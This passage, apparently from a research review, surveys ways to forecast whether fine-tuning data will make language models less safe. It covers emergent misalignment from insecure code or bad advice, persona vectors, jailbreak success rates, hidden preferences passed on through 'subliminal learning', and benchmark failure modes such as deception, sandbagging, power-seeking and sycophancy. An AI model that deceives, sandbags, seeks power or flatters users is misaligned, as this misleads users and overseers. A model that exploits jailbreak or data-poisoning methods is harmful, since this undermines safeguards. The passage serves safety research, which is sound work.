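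Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is used. After training with the plain template, adding the prompt lowered accuracy on the math problems only from 33.4% to 30.0%. The prompt helped less against GCG attacks, which succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning and 37% with the plain template in both training and use.

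Adding safety examples to the math data nearly eliminated harmful answers to requests styled like those examples. It didn't prevent harmful answers when the requests were mixed with math problems, but adding the safety prompt only after fine-tuning greatly reduced them.

Templates still matter in newer tests. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) examined methods for restoring safety after fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5, fine-tuning raised attack success to about 60% whichever template the attacker used. After RESTA, one of these methods, was applied, attack success ranged from 6.4% to 66.4%, depending on the template.

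*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied small models trained to imitate larger ones. The small models became less safe both with and without the chat template, though by different amounts. A company that doesn't know the template may be able to predict that safety will fall, but not by how much.

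## Forecasts made before training

A developer who ranks datasets by risk still doesn't know what to expect from the trained model. Researchers have begun to make numerical forecasts before training, but mostly for emergent misalignment, which is a different failure from jailbreaks and over-refusal. The forecasts did poorly in the one test on jailbreak prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank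 first. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice, and correct advice caused none.

The main test has 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counts as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. The test doesn't measure jailbreaks, because the prompts contain no disguised harmful requests, and it doesn't measure over-refusal. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the ordinary version.

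Counting the bad examples gives only a rough forecast, because the threshold for misalignment varies by subject. In mixtures of 6,000 correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, but only at 75% for code.

To explain the effect, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it, including that character's other habits.

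The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data were wrong, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. This makes the feature a useful early warning, but the researchers measured it in models they had already fine-tuned.

### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers including Runjin Chen and Jack Lindsey, offers a way to look for such characters in the data before training. To find the persona vector, or direction, for a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic", a researcher collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other:

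$$v = \operatorname{mean}\big[a(\text{with trait})\big] - \operatorname{mean}\big[a(\text{without trait})\big]$$

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a later study that builds on this work, reports that the distance fine-tuning moves a model along $v$ correlates strongly with how much the model then shows the trait. This distance can be measured only after fine-tuning, so the correlation is not a forecast.

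A forecast made before training has to use the data. The dataset's score is the average projection difference across its examples. This difference compares each training response with the model's own answer to the same prompt, and Kowal and colleagues used it to rank single examples. A positive score means the training responses show more of the trait, on average, than the model's own answers do. Like a total of gradient scores, this score must be calibrated on earlier training runs before it can serve as a probability.

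The method is most useful for data that look harmless. For example, *Persona Vectors* found that training on math problems with invalid solutions made models more "evil".

However, fine-tuning on text that evokes a persona doesn't always teach the model that persona. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features in four open models that could raise misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did, even in other models. Someone who based a forecast only on the presence of villainous content would probably have rated both datasets as dangerous.

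The link between a persona direction and behaviour can also be more complicated than the correlation suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction while fine-tuning all its weights. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a random push of the same size lowered it. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A forecast based on the assumption that less movement towards the persona always means less misalignment would have wrongly predicted a decrease.

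### Simulating training with an average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, skip the step of naming a trait. They call the forecasting task Data2Behavior, and their method tries to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights:

1. Run the untrained model on every training example, and record its activations at the last token in each layer $l$.
2. Average these activations over the dataset to get one vector per layer, $h^{(l)}$.
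3. Give the untrained model the test prompts. While it answers, add the average to its own activations $a^{(l)}$, multiplied by a strength $s$:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + s\,h^{(l)}$$

4. Use the rate of unsafe answers as the forecast for the trained model.

The idea is that the average contains weak traces of what the data would teach the model, and that adding it to the activations makes those traces visible in the model's answers. For Qwen3-14B, a forecast took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

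The safety test used 200 jailbreak prompts, including some that tell the model to simulate a "Developer Mode". Qwen3-14B answered each one ten times, and 40.75% of its answers were unsafe before any training. These are the forecasts and results for four datasets:

| Training data | Predicted unsafe answers | Actual unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, with safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
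| Harmless instructions, without safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly predicted that all four datasets would make the model less safe, but this was fairly likely anyway because fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. It ranked only two of the six pairs of datasets in the right order. It rated both code datasets as safer than both instruction datasets, but training on code did more damage.

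The size of the changes was no easier to predict. The forecasts missed by 4.0 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the 4.2 points for a forecast of no change (40.75% in all four cases). The actual changes were small, and the smallest, 1.1 points, amounts to 22 of 2,000 answers, so chance may account for part of the mismatch between the forecasts and the results.

The forecast also depends on the strength $s$, and a developer can't know in advance which value will match the effect of training. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and report the "best result", which, according to their appendix, came from the largest value at which the model still wrote coherent text. For the two instruction datasets that value was 2. A strength of 1 would have given forecasts of 43.25% and 46.90%, both much closer to the actual rates, and at 3 the unsafe rate fell to about 1% or less.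 Choosing the largest workable strength will tend to exaggerate the effect of training.

For the instructions with safety topics, subtracting the average at strength 2 raised unsafe answers to 48.00%, slightly more than adding it did. If the average represented what the model would learn from the data, subtracting it should have had roughly the opposite effect from adding it. The rise may partly come from disturbing the model, although adding random vectors made it safer.

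The method did somewhat better on datasets designed to pass on a hidden preference. Qwen3-14B named the panda as its favourite animal 13.4% of the time before training. The forecast for after training was 25.8%, and the actual rate was 30.0%. For a preference for Ronald Reagan, the forecast was a rise from 9.4% to 22.0%, but the rate rose to 98.4%. For New York City, the forecast was a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge detected nothing in any of these datasets, so the activations seem to contain information that these checks miss. However, the activations do not yet reliably predict how much the model will change.

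### Asking AI models for a forecast

A language model can also read the data and estimate the probability of a safety failure. Chen and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale with AlignmentForecastBench, which has more than 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. The failure modes include excessive refusal, harmful compliance (helping with plainly dangerous requests, not jailbreaks), deception, power-seeking, and sandbagging (deliberately doing a task badly).

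Ten of the datasets each teach one failure in one subject. In the history dataset, for example, the assistant refuses ordinary questions about the Renaissance, calling the topic "sensitive". Six datasets contain only correct answers. The other sixteen come from two real fine-tuning collections, Dolci and UltraChat, some with failures mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic option calls this an excellent strategy. The model answers every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. The test set combines the five most capable models with nine held-out datasets. In 95 of its 426 cases (22.3%), the failure increased enough to count.

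The strongest general-purpose models forecast badly when they simply read 100 training examples and a description of the task:

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past cases | 0.682 |
| Three frontier models, also shown how weaker models turned out | 0.72–0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues' four-signal forecaster | 0.801 |

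For two frontier models, forecasts were most accurate with 100 examples and slightly less accurate with 200 or 350. Results from weaker models made forecasts much more accurate, but they are available only if someone has already trained other models on the same data.

The four-signal forecaster gives the language models a narrower job. GPT-5 explores the dataset with search and sampling tools, typically reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some raw examples, and scores how coherently the data push towards each failure mode. A logistic regression fitted to earlier training runs combines four numbers:

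- $r$, how often this failure mode appeared in the earlier runs
- $c$, how coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure mode
- $m$, the highest such score that the dataset gets for any failure mode
- $q$, how often the target model already picks the misaligned option

With each number rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability is

$$p = \sigma\big(-1.97 + 0.96\,r - 0.50\,c + 2.40\,m - 0.19\,q\big)$$

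A case that is average in every respect gets a probability of 12%. The probability rises to 48% if $c$ and $m$ are both one standard deviation higher, and to 71% if the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average. The weight on $c$ is unexpectedly negative because $c$ and $m$ are almost perfectly correlated, so the regression can't separate their effects properly. The forecasts are just as good without $c$.

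The large weight on $m$ fits the persona account of emergent misalignment. A dataset that strongly teaches any one failure tends to cause many others, so its worst feature is a good predictor of how dangerous it is overall.

### How much skill the forecasts have

The four-signal forecaster's Brier score was 0.134. A forecaster who gave every case the same probability of 22.3% would have scored

$$0.223 \times 0.777 \approx 0.173$$

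The improvement is therefore $1 - 0.134/0.173$, or about 23%. A real forecaster would have known the 24.6% rate from the earlier runs, and using that rate gives almost the same baseline, 0.174. The forecasts show skill, but most of the error remains. On the resampled test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time.

A forecaster can also rank cases well but estimate the probability of failure poorly. When the researchers gave the same four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, its AUROC was 0.785, nearly as good as the regression's. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than predicting a 22.3% chance of failure for every case.

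Some of the skill doesn't come from the data at all. Chen and colleagues removed signals one by one and also calculated the AUROC separately within each failure mode and within each dataset:

| Signals used | Brier score | AUROC, all cases | AUROC within a failure mode | AUROC within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ only | 0.153 | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| $r$ and $q$ | 0.148 | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
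| $r$, $q$ and $m$ | 0.133 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

Only the forecast in the last row uses information from reading the dataset. A forecast based only on how common each failure is beats every frontier model that had only the examples and the task description, and it gives about half of the improvement in Brier score. But it can't help a developer choose between datasets, because it gives each failure mode the same probability for every dataset, so its AUROC within a failure mode is exactly 0.5. Reading the data raises AUROC within a failure mode from 0.70 to 0.80.

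The last column shows that, for a fixed dataset, reading the data adds almost nothing to a prediction of which models will fail in which ways. The forecaster mostly estimates how dangerous a dataset is overall, then assumes that the usual failures will follow. The forecaster's reading of the data would therefore be little help to a developer who wants to know whether a particular dataset will cause over-refusal rather than deception.

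The scores are also weak evidence of how well the forecaster can predict over-refusal and harmful compliance. The only failures in the nine test datasets are sycophancy and sandbagging, so the forecaster had to predict whether training on those would affect refusals and compliance. Some providers also blocked the questions about dangerous requests, which left gaps in the results for harmful compliance.

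Flaws in these datasets may be easier to spot than flaws in real ones. GPT-5 had checked that every example in the ten failure datasets contained a failure it could identify, and GPT-5 also inspected the datasets for the forecast. Those ten datasets therefore contain few flaws that GPT-5 can't recognize. Each dataset also has only 1,000 examples, about a thousandth the size of Tülu 3's SFT mixture. The researchers did not test preference training or reinforcement learning.

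Some of the forecast failures are tiny. In 15% of the positive cases outside the harmless datasets, the misaligned option became more common by less than one percentage point. Excluding these cases didn't weaken the results, but a developer would want to know how large a failure will be as well as whether it will be statistically significant.

### From forecasts to cleaner data

Forecasts that identify what is wrong with a dataset should also help to fix it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Their system forecast which failures were likely, and a classifier then removed the conversations that showed them. The process repeated until no failure mode exceeded its normal level, removing 244 conversations in total.

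In all four models tested, fine-tuning on the filtered data caused less misalignment, as measured by multiple-choice questions, than fine-tuning on all the data. Most of the reductions were too small to matter. The largest was in Qwen3.5-4B, where the added misalignment fell from 2.1 to 0.9 percentage points. In GPT-4.1, filtering reduced it only from 1.3 to 1.2 points, while deleting 244 conversations at random reduced it to 0.7. When the researchers replaced 10% of the conversations with sycophantic business advice, which gave the filter more to remove, filtering cut the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

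They also tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with another and a judge rates how concerning the second model's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations, the average rating rose by 0.13 after training on all the data and by 0.09 after training on the filtered data. This small advantage for filtering could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared in shorter conversations of up to ten turns.

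The multiple-choice questions and the conversations may measure different things. A model that picks sycophantic options slightly more often won't necessarily flatter users more in a long exchange. If so, the AUROC of a forecaster trained on multiple-choice results overstates how useful its predictions are.

### Predicting one subject from another

A forecast can also start from a small amount of testing. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to start on big flights of stairs without protective gear. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe advice in that subject and in others, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same for sycophantic advice.

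The rates in two subjects followed a straight line once the researchers had put them on a probit scale. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate in the subject the model trained on and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another subject. The relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Suppose that $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would then give unsafe repair advice 54% of the time, and a model at 50% for medicine would be at 31% for repairs.

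Different models lay close to the same line, which for medical advice and home repairs had an $R^2$ of 0.97 across all five models and many training settings. The spread of unsafe advice into new subjects is therefore much more regular than the word "emergent" suggests.

Fitting a line to known results is easier than predicting new ones, so the researchers also left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four and predicted the fifth. An $R^2$ of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the left-out model's average every time. The median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 scores were negative. The worst was −6.81, for OLMo 3 trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where the true rates hardly varied.

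The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both kinds of advice, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.94 makes the sycophancy forecasts look more accurate than they were. Forecasts with an error of that size can distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 60%, but they are not accurate enough for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

A developer would also need to use one set of grading rules throughout. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied a second, stricter set to the same answers, the share labelled unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. Each set gave a roughly straight line, but a line fitted to rates from one can't be used with rates from the other.

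The main limitation for forecasting is that $p_{\text{in}}$ is measured on the trained model. It can't be calculated from the data alone, because the same medical data produced very different rates under different training settings. The method therefore lets a developer skip some tests, but the developer still has to train the model. The method also applies to unsafe or flattering answers to ordinary questions, and it is unknown whether a similar line connects one type of jailbreak to another, or refusals on one topic to refusals on another.

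### Predicting jailbreaks from behaviour

For jailbreaks, the most successful predictions don't use training data. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict how easy a model is to jailbreak by comparing its answers to a few prompts with those of models already tested.

They first turn every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Let $\mu_{iq}$ be the average vector for model $i$'s answers to prompt $q$. With $m$ prompts, the distance between two models is

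$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{q}\lVert \mu_{iq}-\mu_{jq}\rVert^2}$$

They then place all the models on an eight-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible. They estimate a new model's attack success rate from its position among the models already tested.

The study covered 79 models and 2,622 prompts. In each of 200 trials, the researchers used 50 models with known results to identify which of the other 29 were in the most vulnerable quarter of all 79. With 50 prompts per model, the map alone reached an AUPRC of 0.87, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Combining the map with the share of the 50 prompts that succeeded raised the AUPRC to 0.94.

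With 50 prompts, counting how many succeed is almost as accurate as the combination and doesn't require the map. The map is useful when a developer can run only a few prompts. With five, it reached 0.67, compared with 0.59 for counting.

A map built from answers to harmless prompts predicted attack success about as well as one built from a typical category of harmful prompts. A model's vulnerability to jailbreaks therefore seems to show in how it answers prompts in general. This could help developers who would rather not send dangerous requests to a model.

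The main measure of success was crude, since it counted any answer of at least ten characters without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, mostly agreed on which models were more vulnerable (a correlation of 0.86). The method doesn't predict over-refusal. When the researchers tried to protect models by putting an example refusal before each prompt, the share of harmless prompts the models answered fell from 73% to 41%.

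The AUPRC of 0.94 isn't comparable with the 0.801 AUROC for forecasts from data, because the measures and tasks differ. A developer can also make forecasts from data before paying for a training run, whereas questioning the model has to wait until it has been trained.

Questioning the model can also reveal differences that can't be predicted from its alignment data. Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts. All 100 versions had the same weights and therefore the same alignment data, so a forecast from that data alone would have been the same for all of them, but attack success ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. With 50 test prompts per version, the combined method identified the most vulnerable versions with an AUPRC of 0.86.

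## What the data leave open: training runs, settings and hidden signals

A forecast made only from alignment data is the same for any two models trained on those data. If the models then fail on different prompts, the forecast must be wrong for at least one of them. Their failures can differ because of pretraining, training settings or chance. Alignment data can also contain signals that no reader would notice.

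### Identical safety training, different jailbreaks

Chang and colleagues measured how much models differ when they are aligned on the same data. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of 1-billion-parameter base models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three separate runs per dataset. They gave every base model the same SFT on Tülu 3's data and the same DPO, and repeated this with a second post-training seed that changed only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models.

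Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and WildGuard's judge marked the refusals. For every pair of models, the researchers correlated the non-refusal rates across prompts. They also took the prompts with a non-refusal rate of at least 90% on one model and checked how often those prompts reached the same threshold on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
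|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

A new training run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new pretraining data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered a prediction that new data would matter at least as much as a new run. Hand labels for four of the models also show a gap between the same run and a new run, although its size is uncertain (0.156, 95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

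The correlations in the table are corrected for sampling noise. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the researchers divided each raw correlation $r$ by the reliabilities of the two models:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Splitting a model's answers into two halves of ten gives an estimate of its reliability $\rho$. If the rates from the two halves correlate at $h$, the reliability of all 20 answers is $2h/(1+h)$. For twelve models with the same pretraining data, reliability was about 0.945. The raw correlations were 0.930 between models from the same run and 0.767 between models from different runs. Dividing by 0.945 to correct for sampling noise raises them to 0.98 and 0.81. Sampling noise therefore explains most of the disagreement within a run, but little of the disagreement between runs.

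These figures put a rough upper limit on how well data can predict a model's failures. Suppose a model's failure rate on each prompt is the sum of a part shared by all runs on the same data and an independent part specific to its own run. The correlation between runs then equals the fraction of the variation between prompts that comes from the shared part, so even a perfect forecast from the pretraining and alignment data could explain only about 81% of that variation in a new model.

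Much of that 81% is easy to predict, because some attacks work on nearly every model and some requests are easy for nearly every model to refuse. On 1,212 HarmBench prompts, the researchers subtracted the average strength of each attack template and the average difficulty of each request. The remaining effect of particular combinations of template and request still correlated at 0.946 within a run, but only at 0.421 between runs on the same data. By the same reasoning, data could explain less than half of the variation in which templates work unusually well for which requests.

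The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A developer who looks for the best attack on one model may therefore get a different answer after repeating the pretraining. A model's failures on 50 random prompts were enough to identify its run among all 75 runs with 98% accuracy. Identifying the pretraining dataset of an unfamiliar run was harder. Even with nearly all the prompts, the method was right for only 24 of 50 models, compared with about two expected from guessing.

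### Why repeating the seed doesn't help

In principle, a developer could record the pretraining seed along with the data. To test whether this would help, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed. After safety training, models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset. Keeping only the starting weights or only the order of the pretraining data made no detectable difference.

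In a shorter test, runs with the same seed and code had different weights after the first training step, probably because graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. These tiny differences grow during training, so the seed and the data together don't determine which jailbreaks will work.

Part of the difference between runs shows up in the models' activations. For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a model's activations pointed along its refusal direction. They then replaced this value with the one from another run's model. This closed 49% of the gap between the correlation for two runs and the correlation for one run. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the models agreed less than before.

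That measurement requires finished models. When the researchers tried to predict a run's peculiarities from its base model, before safety training, the result was indistinguishable from zero (0.014). Better methods might do more, but this study offers no way to forecast run-specific failures.

These results all come from small models. The gap between the same run and a new run showed no clear trend with model size. It was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Whether frontier models vary as much is unknown, and repeating the experiment with larger models would be expensive.

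### Failure rates are easier to predict than failing prompts

Pretraining data had much more effect on how often models failed than on which prompts they failed on. Chang and colleagues divided the variation in average non-refusal rates between three sources:

| Prompts and judge | Pretraining data | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, WildGuard (corrected for its errors) | 49% | 32% | 19% |
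| Jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Harmless prompts, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

The data's 49% share of the variation in jailbreak rates has a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. A wide interval is expected because one heavily filtered dataset accounts for half of the variation between the 25 dataset averages. By the judge's count, models trained on that dataset failed to refuse 66% of the time, compared with 46% to 58% for the others. Leaving it out would lower the data's share to about 28%. The result also depends on the choice of judge, so the study doesn't establish whether the data or the training run has more influence on jailbreak rates.

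The result is clearer for harmless prompts, where the interval for the training run's share is 50% to 89% and the interval for the data's share is 0% to 30%. Two developers with the same pretraining and alignment data could get noticeably different rates of over-refusal by chance.

These are shares of a fairly small total, since the standard deviation of the jailbreak rate across the 150 models was only about five percentage points. All the models had the same alignment data, so someone who knew the rates for a few of them could have predicted another's reasonably well. A second experiment showed that the rate is harder to predict from the text of the data alone.

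### Replacing the safety data

The main comparison varied the pretraining data and kept the safety data fixed. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the safety training after replacing the 110,800 safety examples in the SFT mixture with the same number from other public collections, including BeaverTails and NVIDIA's safety data. They did not change DPO.

The new models' average non-refusal rate fell from 0.49 to 0.25. On two other pretraining datasets, it fell from 0.523 to 0.364 and from 0.521 to 0.382. The researchers had expected the new models to be easier to jailbreak. This was a reasonable guess under the coverage hypothesis, because the removed data included WildJailbreak's training prompts, and 2,000 of the 3,212 test prompts come from WildJailbreak's test set.

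Counting refusals would not have predicted this either. Each safety set contains 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts. The original set also has 10,087 refusals of harmless prompts and the replacement has none, so an auditor who counted all refusals would have expected the replacement to make models less cautious. The original set contains 225 harmful responses, compared with none in the replacement, but the experiment can't show whether those caused the difference. The replacement set may include disguised requests too.

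A second registered prediction also failed. The researchers expected two models from the same pretraining run to fail on similar prompts even if their safety data differed, with a correlation above 0.811, but the correlation was 0.558. The pretraining run is therefore the main influence on which jailbreaks work, but only when the alignment data stay the same.

Nearly all of the shortfall came from WildJailbreak's prompts, on which the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on HarmBench's jailbreaks. Removing WildJailbreak's training prompts may have changed how models handle that style of attack in particular, even though the models became safer on average. If so, safety data have a recognizable effect on how models respond to the kinds of prompt the data cover. The evidence is limited to one replacement set and, for the correlations above, three base models.

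### How many models an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of two datasets produces safer models. Chance differences between runs can hide the answer or reverse it. With $n$ pretraining runs per dataset and $m$ post-training seeds per run, the standard error of a dataset's average failure rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n\,m}}$$

For jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ at 2.7 percentage points and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ at 2.1. The standard error is 3.44 points with one model per dataset and 1.99 with three models from separate runs. Adding post-training seeds reduces the error less, to 2.93 with four seeds on a single run.

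The error on a difference between two datasets is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. With one model each, it is $3.44 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.9$ points. A difference has to be about 1.96 times its standard error to count as significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. All figures in this table are in percentage points:

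| Prompts | Runs per dataset | Error on one average | Error on the difference | Smallest significant difference | True difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 1 | 3.44 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 1.99 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Harmless | 1 | 4.51 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 17.9 |
| Harmless | 3 | 2.60 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 10.3 |

The averages for the 25 pretraining datasets have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so one model per dataset is too few for most comparisons. Comparing two datasets with one model each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Detecting a true five-point difference with 80% probability would take eight pretraining runs per dataset. These points also come from the judge's scores, which overstate failures nearly twofold, so a five-point difference in the table corresponds to less than three points by human labels.

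An auditor can compare two alignment datasets more cheaply by training the same base model on both, which largely cancels out the effect of the pretraining run. If only the post-training seed varied, the error on the difference would be $2.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.0$ points with one model per dataset, and the test would detect a true difference of 8.3 points 80% of the time. The 24-point drop from replacing the safety data is far larger than that. But the same replacement lowered the rate by only 14 to 16 points in models pretrained on the other two datasets. A result from one base model may therefore overstate or understate the effect on another.

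Even the order of the preference pairs can affect over-refusal. Chang and colleagues ran DPO on one SFT model with the pairs in three different orders. The three resulting models refused 37.3%, 30.9% and 29.7% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. When they repeated the first run with the same SFT model and the same order, the new model refused 36.7%, so most of the difference came from the order.

Testing adds further noise. Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times on the same 440 unsafe requests, with some randomness in its word choice. The scores varied from test to test, generally more after fine-tuning than before. A developer who trains one model and tests it once can't separate this noise from the effect of the data.

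### Learning rate and early stopping

One dataset can also lead to different outcomes under different training settings. The best evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure-code version gave significantly worse answers to 240 unrelated prompts than its secure-code version.

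GPT-4o became misaligned, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both seeds the researchers tried. Three others did so with only one. For example, Llama-3.1-70B's gap on a ten-point scale was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other. Whether a yes-or-no forecast for that model was right would have depended on the seed.

The outcome also depended on when training stopped. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every five steps over roughly 40 steps. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that ended up misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding task without significant misalignment. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task with one seed and all of it with the other, and its behaviour outside the task got worse only later.

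OpenAI doesn't give customers access to such checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and isn't part of the dataset. At 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and the misalignment gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points.

Early stopping probably looks better in these results than it would in practice. Schreiber and Goldstein picked the safe checkpoints after testing all of them, and a checkpoint without significant misalignment may still be slightly misaligned. Early stopping also failed on a dataset of reckless medical advice, where all 12 models became misaligned and none had a safe checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task. A forecaster could have predicted misalignment from the medical data without knowing the seed or the stopping point, but both mattered for insecure code.

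Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment increased as the training loss fell in most of their experiments. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found none that was meaningfully better. Settings may therefore matter mainly because they determine how thoroughly a model learns the data.

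Both studies can be right, because a model's score on a coding task can level off while its training loss is still falling. Misalignment could therefore grow after the model appears to have learned the task. If so, a forecast might be more accurate if it specified the final training loss as well as the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict how harmless its answers will be afterwards. A simple regression on the activations for the test questions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions. Fitting the regression requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it can't forecast results before fine-tuning, but it could reduce the testing needed afterwards.

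### Reinforcement learning after the safety data

Developers often continue with reinforcement learning after SFT and DPO, and there is little evidence about how this changes refusals. Chang and colleagues tested three stages of the released OLMo 2 1B model, whose reinforcement learning added no safety data:

| Stage | Jailbreaks not refused | Plain harmful requests not refused | Harmless prompts answered |
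|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.8% | 14.7% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 38.7% | 22.8% | 69.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 22.8% | 70.0% |

DPO accounts for most of the change. The further rise of four points on jailbreaks matches the direction of the small safety loss in the last stage of the 8B Tülu 3 model. But this rise comes from one model, and changing only the order of the DPO pairs moved refusal rates on both jailbreak test sets by about six points. A forecast for the finished model still has to allow for some change during reinforcement learning, especially if that stage is longer than it was here.

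### Subliminal learning

Data can also teach a model something that a reader wouldn't find in them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their basic experiment:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats.
2. Have it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. Remove any output that mentions cats.
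4. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers.

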